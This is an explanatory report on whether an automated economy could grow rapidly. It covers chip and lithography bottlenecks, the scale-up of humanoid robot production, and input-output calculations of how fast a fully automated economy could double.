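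Alex Ellery, who has worked on printing motors from lunar materials, suggests replacing transistors with vacuum tubes. A tube needs metal electrodes, a heated filament and an airtight case, but no ultra-pure crystal. But tubes are large and use a lot of power. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes, weighed 27 tonnes and used about 150 kilowatts. At that rate, a tube version of the 3,500-transistor processor in the Apple II, a home computer from 1977, would weigh about 5 tonnes and use 30 kilowatts, ten times as much power as a whole Autofac. Later tubes were smaller and used less power, but not by enough to run modern AI. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and the same number of ENIAC's tubes would use more electricity than the United States. To use fewer tubes, Ellery would build simple neural networks directly as circuits instead of programming a general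 computer.

Mechanical logic uses no electronics. The Z1, which the German engineer Konrad Zuse finished in 1938, calculated with sliding metal plates at about one step a second, and often jammed. Mechanical control works better for fixed, repetitive movements, like those of a music box or an automatic loom. Jensen uses it for most of the 23,500 other pieces of equipment in his simulation, while the robots with imported electronics handle anything that requires judgement.

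| Approach | What people have demonstrated | Main drawback | Could it control motors? | Could it run advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import modern chips | Routine use in robots and 3D printers | Growth depends on outside supply | Yes | Yes |
| Make older chips | Mass production, including AI processors made without EUV light | More chips and more power for the same work | Yes | Yes, at a higher cost |
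| Build small fabs | Simple circuits | Low output and large transistors | Simple control | No |
| Use vacuum tubes | Whole computers in the 1940s and 1950s | Tonnes of equipment and tens of kilowatts | Simple control | No |
| Use mechanical logic | Looms and a slow computer | Very low speed | Fixed movements | No |

A replicator that makes its own control chips but imports its AI processors, or uses AI in a distant data centre, is therefore much more practical than one that makes everything. But an automated economy that keeps doubling also has to expand its data centres, which requires making more AI processors.

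### How much could AI speed up chipmaking?

AI can already do some of the work of designing chips and running fabs. The National Academies suggested in 2024 that AI and other tools might cut the number of software engineers needed to design a complex chip from 300 or 400 to 30 or 40. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* estimates that using AI to schedule the construction of a fab could save about two months. In 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral, partly to explore how AI could help develop and operate its machines.

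The Samsung engineer thinks that even AI that did all office work ten times as fast as people would speed up the growth of advanced chip capacity only modestly. Over the following two or three years, capacity would grow by 17% to 18% a year instead of 14%, cutting the doubling time from 5.3 years to a little over four. Adding humanoid robots would hardly help, because machines already move and process the wafers in a modern fab, and people mainly do repairs.

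The engineer describes this estimate as a guess, and ASML's plans suggest that it is too low. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. At 30% a year, capacity would double in 2.6 years. Existing designs can also improve. ASML's main EUV machine now processes 230 wafers an hour, 44% more than the previous model's 160. The engineer would change their mind if AI helped ASML go from making about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, which would take growth of 75% a year, far more than anything ASML has announced.

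The estimate also covers only the first few years. It assumes ASML's suppliers expand at roughly their present pace, but robots could eventually build more factories for them. Some delays would remain, such as the months a wafer spends in the fab and the weeks of testing needed to find machines that wear out early.

### Could chips limit the growth of automated industry?

Binder, a physicist by training, calculates that a fully automated economy using present production methods could double in size about once a year. A reader commenting on his post suggested that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle. The reader doubted that this would prevent fast growth altogether, but wanted someone to look into it.

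Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the machinery and buildings that such an economy needs, even if computing is expensive, and that if new fabs take a long time to build, the economy can start more of them in advance. The reader answered that this depends on whether money can overcome the difficulty of expanding "a very complex sector with long lead times", and that the limit might appear at the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail, and that his data might hide a shortage because they group chips with other products.

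Binder's figures support the claim about cost. In his fastest-growing economy, electronics of all kinds account for 6.4% of output, compared with 1.1% today. Data centres account for 0.5%. But an economy can still depend on a product that makes up a small share of its costs. If every robot needs a processor, the number of working robots can't grow faster than the supply of processors, however cheap they are.

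Starting fabs early could also work in theory. Suppose a fab takes three years to build and chip output has to double every year. The fabs opening over the next three years must then have seven times the capacity of those already running. If builders spend evenly during construction, the wait makes a fab about 3.4 times as expensive, because the resources could have been growing elsewhere. An economy could afford that if fabs were 1% or 2% of its capital. For comparison, Binder notes that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

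Companies have to order fabs three years before anyone needs the chips, so at the start of an industrial explosion, the only new fabs would be those begun under ordinary conditions. The supply of EUV lithography machines would also fall far short of what rapid growth requires. ASML has shipped a little over 300 in total, so doubling that number in one year would take about six times as many as it shipped in 2025, and doubling it again the next year would take about twelve times as many. If shipments grow by 30% a year, the number of machines in use cannot keep growing faster than that for long.

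ASML already has trouble meeting demand from a much smaller boom. In October 2026 it reported record sales but warned that it could not keep up with AI-related orders (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026). It expected demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and some customers wanted to reserve machines for 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). New fabs have also been late, and Bisnow, a property news site, reports that data centres are outbidding them for materials, electricity and workers. Automated construction would relieve the shortage of workers, but it would not make lithography machines arrive sooner.

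### What the memory shortage adds

The memory shortage of 2026 shows what can happen when demand for one kind of chip rises suddenly. In 2024, Bain's *Technology Report* warned that a rise in demand of about 20% would probably cause a chip shortage. An economy that doubled every year would need about 100% more chips each year.

AI data centres need so much memory that they helped cause a shortage. Heise's *Lithography systems*, a news article from early 2026, attributes ASML's record orders to AI and predicts that the memory shortage will play a big role in the company's business. Memory makers account for about a third of ASML's machine sales, according to Tom's Hardware, so they compete with processor makers for some of the same equipment.

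High prices did not quickly produce more memory. According to Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*, memory makers were raising investment only modestly and spending much of it on new products instead of extra capacity, because they feared another glut. This supports Binder to some extent, since the companies could have built more if they had been sure of demand. But fabs begun after the shortage appeared would still have opened too late to prevent it. New suppliers also have to pass Nvidia's tests before it will use their memory, which takes several quarters according to *Physical layer*, a wiki page on AI hardware.

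Until new fabs are ready, AI companies can get more memory only by outbidding other buyers, such as phone and computer makers. An industrial explosion could begin the same way, by diverting chips from consumer products to robots and data centres, but this would not last long. Once AI used half of all memory, for example, taking the rest could at most double its supply.

Some parts of the chip industry have grown much faster. The packaging that joins AI processors to their memory was also in short supply, and TSMC roughly doubled its capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. This shows that capacity at one bottleneck can double annually without automated labour. But packaging started from a small base, and it does not need EUV machines because its patterns are much coarser than those on the chips.

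Another reader of Binder's post asked whether the problem was chips in general or only the most advanced ones. If the bottleneck is mainly EUV machines, AI companies could use processors like the A100, which older machines can print. ASML shipped 131 of these older machines in 2025, nearly three times the number of EUV machines, and Nikon makes similar ones. But older machines need several exposures to print one fine layer, and fabs that use them also take years to build. Switching would let chip output grow sooner, but each robot the AI controls would require more wafers and electricity.

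## How much of robot production do robots do today?

An industrial explosion would need robots as well as chips, and existing robots would have to build most of the new ones. So far, robots do only part of this work. In the plants that companies advertise as "robots building robots", machines carry parts, do some of the assembly and help with testing and storage. People still do the most delicate assembly, and most of the expensive components come from other factories.

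### The plants of 2026

The Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory for humanoid robots in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) puts its capacity at 10,000 robots a year. UBTECH's own humanoids work there alongside human staff, stacking, unstacking, loading and carrying goods and materials. China.org.cn's *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (2026) lists other equipment for the final assembly area: robot arms that can safely work beside people, driverless vehicles, rotating workbenches and power-assisted manipulators. These manipulators are usually lifting aids that a person steers, so people probably still do much of the assembly. Each finished robot is then tested for more than four hours.

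The Chinese carmaker XPENG has begun automated production of its IRON humanoid. *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (Electrical Technology, 2026) calls XPENG's plant the world's first of its kind, although UBTECH had made a similar claim a month earlier. *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that robots assemble other robots at Agile Robots in Munich, but people still work on the hands and do the final assembly. *New factory in China opens for humanoid robot mass production* (Australian Manufacturing) reports that EngineAI, another Chinese company, has automated gluing, laser welding and "locking", which probably means driving screws.

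A plant's stated capacity is a poor guide to how many robots it makes. UBTECH's chief executive said in March that the company aimed to produce 10,000 robots in 2026 (CnTechPost, *UBTech partners with Siemens to accelerate mass production of humanoid robots*, 2026). In the first half of the year, before the Liuzhou plant opened, it sold 921 full-size humanoids (over 160 centimetres tall, and neither toys nor remote-controlled) and about 15,000 smaller ones. In the United States, Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year at its RoboFab plant. Denain and Rivière estimate that it makes between 150 and 500 in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI.

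Three Chinese plants each advertise a capacity of about 10,000 robots a year, but at very different speeds. UBTECH quotes one robot every 10 minutes and EngineAI one every 15. A line that Leju and Dongfang Precision opened in March makes one every 30 minutes, according to CnTechPost's *Automated factory capable of building 1 robot every 30 minutes* (2026). At those speeds, 10,000 robots would take about 1,700, 2,500 and 5,000 hours of running time, so the figure looks more like a round number than a measured limit. Building a robot also takes much longer than the interval between finished robots. UBTECH's test alone takes four hours, so at full speed at least 24 robots would have to be in testing at any moment.

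In August, Tesla was building several hundred Optimus humanoids a week in Fremont, California, up from a few dozen in the spring. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, takes these figures from the news site The Information. Tesla keeps most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data. Those that work in its factories do preprogrammed tasks in supervised areas.

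Tesla's managers reportedly want to reach 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026 and eventually 20,000. In its October quarterly update, Tesla described Fremont as an "Early Ramp" and gave no capacity or production rate (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). A headline that month on TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* nevertheless presented the 20,000 as imminent. A second plant in Texas, with a long-term planned capacity of 10 million robots a year, was still under construction in September (Zhou, *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*, 2026).

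Worldwide totals depend on what counts as a humanoid. China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, 97% of the world's total, according to China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy cited by EconoTimes, counted 36,000 sales in the same period, but only 6,000 were full-size robots with AI. The rest included small, wheeled and preprogrammed models. Ordinary industrial robots are far more common, and China made about 635,000 in the first seven months of the year.

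### Robots have built robots since 1981

Freitas and Merkle describe a more ambitious plan from Japan, where the Ministry of International Trade and Industry supported a study of "unmanned manufacturing" from 1973 to 1976. The proposed factory would make about 2,000 different parts with a crew of ten, replacing a conventional factory of about 750 workers. Its planners explicitly wanted it to be able to expand and reproduce itself. The study led to a seven-year research programme costing 12 billion yen, about $57 million at the time.

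In January 1981, the Japanese company FANUC opened a $38 million plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots made other robots, and where one or two of the three daily shifts ran with nobody present. FANUC expected to produce $70 million worth of goods in the first year with 100 staff, and $300 million worth five years later with 200. That would have been less than a tenth of the usual workforce for the same output. But the plant could not compete on cost and eventually closed.

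FANUC tried again in 1998. In the new plant, a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a camera system and force sensors to correct for parts that were slightly out of place. Freitas and Merkle count these robots as self-replicating "given parts", which puts them in the same class as the laboratory robots that assemble copies from finished modules. Another Japanese company, Yamazaki Mazak, automated an earlier stage of production, using automated machine tools to cut components for more machine tools.

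In 1995 the computer scientist Raj Reddy listed "95% self-replicating systems" among the challenges AI could meet within 20 years. By 2004, engineers had automated many simple, high-volume assembly jobs, but people still did most of the work of routing wires and mounting optics and sensors. Factories usually found it cheaper to leave such jobs to people than to automate everything. Programmers also had to develop and debug each automated process separately, and more capable AI might change this part of the problem most.

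### What goes into a humanoid

A humanoid built at a test plant in Beijing has more than 1,000 parts, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Actuators account for roughly 40% to 60% of a humanoid's cost. A typical actuator contains a motor, bearings, a sensor that measures the joint's angle, and a reducer, which is a set of gears that lowers the motor's output speed and increases its turning force. Some joints instead use a screw, which converts the motor's rotation into a straight push or pull.

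Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each component with the number a humanoid needs. The table shows how many humanoids the current supply of each component could equip per year if no other industry used it.

| Component | Job in the robot | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Gears for joints that carry weight, such as the thighs | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Gears for joints such as the elbows | 500,000 |
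| Strain wave reducers | Compact gears for the wrists and fingers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | Measure the turning force at a joint | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | Measure the angle of a joint | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | Convert rotation into a strong push or pull | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws | Convert rotation into a push or pull | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | Coordinate the motors | 3.75 million |
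| Servo motors | Move the joints | 4.5 million |

Reducers are the tightest limit. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid in the estimate needs six. That humanoid has fairly simple hands, whereas Tesla's hands have dozens of actuators each. If other companies built similar hands, a humanoid might need three times as many reducers or more. Still, reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they need micrometre rather than nanometre accuracy and don't require a cleanroom.

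Batteries and cameras do not limit robot production. Factories make about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, so 10 million humanoids with 2 kilowatt-hours each would use 1% of the supply. The motors need strong magnets, usually made with the rare-earth metal neodymium, and most of these come from China. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* points out that humanoids also share many components with electric cars, which gives China a further advantage. The AI processors are a separate problem, because they depend on the chip industry.

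A robot assembly plant can therefore automate all its own work and still depend on suppliers who have not automated theirs. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that suppliers of many of the most expensive components are only beginning to prepare for large-scale production.

### How fast could output grow?

Factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and annual output had been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière do not expect this growth to last, because output started very small and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of robot arms, a mature product, was about 570,000 and took eight years to double.

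To estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, Denain and Rivière looked at how war had affected the production of other complex goods. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the annual growth factor became 2.2 times as large. In the most comparable cases, the multiplier was between 1.4 and 2.2. Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, currently have an annual growth factor of about 1.22. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 1.7, which is a doubling time of about 16 months. For mature types of robot in general, Denain and Rivière estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

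They then checked this against the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of parts. A new plant takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. If demand surged at the end of 2027, reducer makers might increase output 10 to 30 times by the end of 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable by then and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simpler hands. These estimates assume that people run the factories. Robots that could build robots would speed up production, but probably only after the first few waves.

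In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd (2025) reaches a much higher figure by looking at car factories. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. If manufacturers could turn half of that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million, which Todd rounds to a billion a year. He thinks this might take less than five years. If car factories were unsuitable, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled annually.

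Weight is a poor guide here, as is closure by mass, because the parts that limit production are light. A billion humanoids would need 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now, at six per robot. A reader of Todd's post similarly objected that electric cars are simple compared with robots, whose many joints need precise assembly and individual calibration, and thought that scaling up would take 20 years. Todd acknowledges that some component might be a bottleneck and says he would like to hear from people who know manufacturing.

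The two forecasts are easier to reconcile over a longer period. Going from 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 to a billion a year would take between six and seven doublings. At 10 to 16 months per doubling, output would reach a billion between 2036 and 2039. Todd expects AI to shorten the process, and guesses that superintelligent AI could make it 2 to 10 times as fast as past industrial expansions.

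Todd also assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, so a $100,000 robot would cost about $10,000 after ten doublings. Early figures from UBTECH are close to that rate. It earned about 760,000 yuan per full-size humanoid in 2025, based on figures in Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*, and about 640,000 in the first half of 2026. That is a 16% fall over six months in which its cumulative unit sales nearly doubled. But these figures reflect prices rather than costs, and the mix of models may have changed.

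### Dexterity and reliability in late 2026

Hands remain the main difficulty. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Optimus's hands are fragile and that Tesla's suppliers have struggled to maintain quality at higher volumes. In October, Elon Musk moved the target for customer deliveries to late 2027, citing problems with the hands, durability and AI. Lambert reports that XPENG and Boston Dynamics face the same problems.

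Robots do better when the task is narrow. In June, the Chinese company AgiBot ran a humanoid around the clock for six days on a production line for tablet computers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). That is good evidence of endurance, but to judge the quality of the work we would also need to know how many mistakes the robot made and how often a person had to step in. UBTECH hopes its Walker robots will reach 80% of human productivity by 2027, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

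Robots may not need human-like hands for most factory work. Denain and Rivière point out that the company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers by using better software to make up for the hardware. A factory can also redesign parts to make them easier to grip, although this helps less with loose cables.

Errors do less damage in assembly than in chipmaking, where one bad step can ruin a chip. Suppose a robot assembles another robot from 1,000 parts and needs five minutes of human help with 1% of them. A person would spend only 50 minutes on each finished robot. That would be a large saving for a manufacturer, but the supply of helpers would still limit growth. Making and fitting replacements for worn-out robot hands would add to the work.

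### Two measures of progress

The number of human working hours needed to make each robot would be the most direct measure of how close robots are to building themselves. It would include all human work along the supply chain, from mining to testing the finished machine. If robots did all of this work, the number would be zero.

Some data exist on human labor in final assembly. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab to make 10,000 robots a year. If each works 2,000 hours a year, that is 100 hours per robot. Denain and Rivière estimate that plants making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, or 8 to 24 hours per robot at the same annual hours. Both figures are plans or projections, and neither includes suppliers' work.

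The human work in a robot's whole supply chain can be roughly estimated from the robot's cost. UBTECH kept 44.7% of its revenue as gross profit in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). If that margin also applied to its full-size humanoids, each cost about $50,000 to make. If half of this eventually pays wages somewhere in the chain, at an average of $10 an hour, each robot would take 2,500 hours of human work. A plant that eliminated 100 hours of assembly would remove only 4% of that work. The wage and the wage share are guesses, but economists could replace them with figures from national input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

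The other useful measure is the share of value bought in, which is the part of a robot's production cost that goes on components and materials from outside the system. It is the opposite of closure by value. UBTECH's cost of sales was about 55% of revenue, so the parts in its products cannot have cost more than that. This is only a loose limit, because the figure covers everything UBTECH sells and includes its production staff's wages. Dividing by revenue can also mislead, because a company could lower the share by raising its prices. Researchers could start a better estimate from Denain and Rivière's public list of components by adding each part's price and manufacturer.

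Neither measure is enough alone. If UBTECH bought a reducer factory, the share of value it buys from suppliers would fall, even if people still did all the work there. If an outside supplier automated its factory, human hours would fall, but UBTECH would still depend on that supplier to expand.

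## How fast could a fully automated economy double?

If robots did all the work of making robots, from mining to final testing, a shortage of people would no longer limit how many robots industry could make. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines, buildings and power stations could together produce more of themselves. Binder calculates from American industrial data that the doubling time would be about a year with present production methods, and four to eight months if industry adapted its methods to robots. Both figures assume that robots can do every job in production and that their owners reinvest everything.

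### Why labour limits growth today

A company that buys a second set of machines but hires nobody to run them gets little extra output, and the same is true of a whole economy. In a standard economic model where a third of income goes to the owners of machines and buildings, doubling the machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by only 26%. The larger stock also costs twice as much to maintain, so further investment eventually stops being profitable. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment.

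Robots would remove this limit because factories can make them. An economy that doubled its machines, buildings, robots and computers together could double its output, as long as it did not run short of land or natural resources. Using growth theory, the economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it on its own.

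### What input-output tables record

Calculating the growth rate requires knowing what each industry needs from the others, which input-output tables record. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the ore, electricity and machining needed to make a dollar's worth of aluminium, and the column for aircraft lists how much aluminium their makers buy. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the answers to build tables covering about 400 industries. The latest detailed set is for 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns, which matters because equipment such as a steelworks' furnace stays in use after the ore is used up.

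The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners who feared a war with the Soviet Union then used the method to study how fast industry could switch back to making weapons. The steel projection is good evidence that the tables can track physical production through five fairly ordinary years, but an economy that doubled every year would soon look very different from the one the tables describe.

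### Von Neumann's growth model

Besides the universal constructor, von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. In such an economy, every product has three uses. Industries use it up as an input, install it to replace worn-out equipment, or add it to the equipment they already have. If the whole economy grows at a rate g, each industry must add g times its existing equipment every year, so for each product

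output = inputs used up + replacements + g × equipment in use.

With one such equation for every product, the whole system is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x is the list of outputs, A gives the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, D gives the replacements it needs, and B gives the equipment it must have. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g that balances all the equations for some mix of industries. At any higher rate, at least one product would run short, whatever the mix.

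An economy that makes only machines and energy shows how this works. Suppose that producing one machine a year takes 0.5 machines and 0.2 units of energy, that producing one unit of energy a year takes 3 machines, and that nothing wears out. The economy starts with 110 machines. If 50 of them work in factories, they make 100 new machines a year and use 20 units of energy. The other 60 machines work in power stations and produce exactly those 20 units. So 110 machines make 100 a year, and the growth rate is

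g = 1 / (0.5 + 0.2 × 3) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.6) = 0.91 a year.

The number of machines doubles in about nine months. If no power stations were needed, all the machines could work in factories, the growth rate g would be 1 / 0.5 = 2 a year, and the number would double in about four months. The power stations therefore account for more than half of the nine months.

No other way of dividing the machines works better. With 60 in the factories, the remaining 50 would generate enough energy to make only 83 machines a year. With 40 in the factories, there would be plenty of energy, but they could make only 80. Wear also slows growth. If a tenth of the machines wore out every year, g would fall to 0.81 and the doubling time would rise to just over ten months.

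### The result for American industry

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solved these equations for 398 American industries. He first treated labour as free, then added the cost of the robots and data centres that would replace it. The table shows annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets.

| How industry uses its equipment | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
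|---|---|---|---|
| As it does now | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| At full capacity during existing shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
| Emergency use, around the clock with normal maintenance | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

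The figures for emergency use come from a survey that asks manufacturers how much they could produce in a crisis such as a war. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. Robots could change tools and repair machines faster than people do, but cutting tools would still wear out and hot equipment would have to cool.

A robot body is expected to cost $30,000. If the robot works almost all the time and its labour is worth $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in about six weeks. A $425,000 AI server could replace about 130 people, since each person works only about 2,000 hours a year. Binder estimates that the server would pay for itself in about a week, but his figures give about two and a half weeks at $70,000 per worker a year.

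The economy would take much longer to double than a robot takes to pay for itself, because robots need other equipment to work with. In an economy growing at the maximum rate, robots would account for only 1.4% of output, while construction would account for almost 20% (5% today) and machinery for 17% (1% today). The United States has far too little construction and machinery production to start growing that fast.

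In Binder's table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips stretches the doubling time at emergency use from 11 months to 18. That is still fast growth, but it does not really support his claim that such a rise would not significantly affect the growth rate. The last column also shows roughly what would happen if robots were slow, because a robot that takes ten times as long to do a job costs about ten times as much per job.

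Computing could cost far more than ten times the expected amount. In a reply to a reader, posted as djbinder, Binder accepted that costs 1,000 times higher could be "a strong drag on economic growth", though he expected them to fall quickly. His figures imply that renting the computing to replace one worker would cost about $1,100 a year. At the top of the range he cites, matching a human brain would take 100 times as much computing and cost about $110,000 a year. That is more than the worker's pay, so companies would keep the worker. The assumption that AGI does human work at a competitive cost excludes this possibility.

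Binder also made the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data have known problems, growth rates ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The United States' rate on these tables was also 0.54, so the result does not depend on anything unusual about American industry. He could not find reliable data for China.

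### Ore, oil and electricity

The basic calculation assumes that mines and wells stay as productive as they are now. But companies tend to use the best deposits first, and later ones need more equipment for every tonne. Binder tested this by raising the equipment that mining and drilling require. At emergency use, doubling the requirement lowers the growth rate from 0.79 a year to 0.70. Five times as much equipment lowers it to 0.50, and ten times to 0.32.

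Most of that reduction comes from oil and gas. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first few doublings, because industry uses much more iron than any other metal and good iron ore is plentiful. Copper is more of a problem. Its ore has gone from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's equipment would require mining roughly the same amount again. New mines would then work ore with 0.37% copper and need about 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of metal.

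An economy ten times as large would mine ore containing about 0.15% copper and need 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could avoid much of this by using aluminium instead of copper, though motors with aluminium windings are about 30% larger.

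The strongest motor magnets contain a little dysprosium, a rare-earth metal that keeps them working at high temperatures. Dysprosium occurs with much larger amounts of other rare earths, so a miner who wants more of it has to dig up and process the others too. Binder estimates that at five times today's production, each tonne of dysprosium would take four times as much mining equipment as it does now.

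Oil would run short much sooner than metals. People have already extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, roughly half of what is recoverable. Binder attributes about 500 billion of these to building today's factories, machines and other structures. Doubling that stock while running the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, but only about 1,500 billion remain. Natural gas would last longer and coal longer still, but burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

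An automated economy would therefore probably have to run mostly on electricity from other sources. At the costs expected for 2030, Binder calculates that the economy would grow at a rate of 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. It would double in about 17 and 18 months respectively, compared with 11 months for fossil fuels at today's extraction costs. A reader pointed out, and Binder agreed, that four hours of storage will not keep a factory running through the night. Without batteries, solar power gives a rate of 0.68, but this assumes that factories can run around the clock on power available only during the day. Factories would need larger batteries or have to stand idle at night, so both solar growth rates are too high unless solar power and storage become cheaper than Binder assumed.

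### How construction lags slow growth

The equations so far treat new equipment as productive as soon as it is made. In practice, workers have to deliver it, install it and often put up a building around it. This construction lag matters little in an economy that grows by 3% a year, but in one that doubles every year, resources tied up for two years could otherwise have grown fourfold.

Let r be the growth rate without any lag and L the lag in years. Equipment that starts work today consists of goods that factories made L years ago, when output was smaller by a factor of e<sup>−gL</sup>. The actual growth rate is therefore

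g = r × e<sup>−gL</sup>.

Since g appears on both sides, it is easiest to find by guessing and adjusting. With r = 0.8 and a half-year lag, a guess of 0.59 makes the right-hand side 0.8 × e<sup>−0.295</sup>, or about 0.60, which is close to the guess. The half-year lag raises the doubling time from about 10 months to 14. A two-year lag lowers g to 0.38, for a doubling time of 22 months.

Long lags also reduce the benefit of better technology. Suppose engineers double every machine's productivity, raising r from 0.8 to 1.6. Without a lag, the economy would grow twice as fast. With a two-year lag, g rises only from 0.38 to 0.54, a little over 40%. An economy that already grows quickly would gain more from shortening the lag.

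Binder uses separate lags for buildings and equipment. The average lag for a building is about half its construction time, because builders install some materials at the beginning and others just before it opens. He thinks robot crews working around the clock could build a factory in three to six months, which would mean an average lag of about two or three months. He uses more cautious figures in his summary, six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The next table shows how the growth rate falls as he adds the complications one by one.

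| What the calculation includes | Current use | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Also construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Also consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With everything except consumption included, the economy doubles in 14 months if equipment runs at emergency rates and in 9 months if it never stops. To allow for costlier mining and energy, Binder doubles the equipment needed for mining and drilling. He intends this to cover the switch from fossil fuels too, but it reduces growth much less than switching to nuclear or solar power does in his separate estimates.

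Consumption roughly halves the growth rate. The last row assumes that people save as in a standard economic model, giving up some consumption now to have more later. With this assumption, the doubling time at emergency use is about 26 months. Binder doubts that such models can predict what would happen, because countries and companies that reinvested more would quickly overtake the others. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice the size of the second after two years.

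Even some economists who assume full automation expect much slower growth than this. Korinek and Suh simulated an economy that reaches full automation within 20 years. *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) reports that growth rises to about 18% a year, doubling output in just over four years. Output also doubles every four years in a scenario where automation takes only five years.

Much of the gap probably comes from the mix of industries. The United States produced about $19.5 trillion of goods and services in 2017 and had roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, including houses, shops and hospitals. If it kept that mix, reinvested half its output, and lost 6% of its assets a year to wear, its assets would grow by about 13% or 14% a year. That is closer to Korinek and Suh's result than to Binder's. Binder's economy grows faster because it builds mostly factories and machines.

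### Methods designed for robots

The calculations above keep the production methods of 2017 and only replace the workers. In the third part of his series, Binder also lets the methods change, but only to ones that industry uses or has used. He gives each industry its own construction lag. He assumes AI would eliminate the time spent on permits and match the fastest construction on record, although some steps, such as hardening concrete and curing furnace linings, would still take time. At emergency use, the starting growth rate is 0.68 a year.

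He is most confident about removing everything that companies buy only because they employ people. Robots don't need offices, canteens, payroll departments or lorries with driver's cabs. Cutting these raises the growth rate to 0.88, mainly because offices account for so much construction.

Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. A machine built to last 30 years makes sense when the economy grows slowly. If the economy doubles every year, it will be about a billion times larger by the time the machine wears out, so nearly all of the machine's work will come when the economy is so large that the work hardly matters. A cheaper machine that lasts a few years would be a better investment. But nobody has measured how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be. Binder's upper estimates came from the AI model Claude, and he acknowledges that no empirical data supports them.

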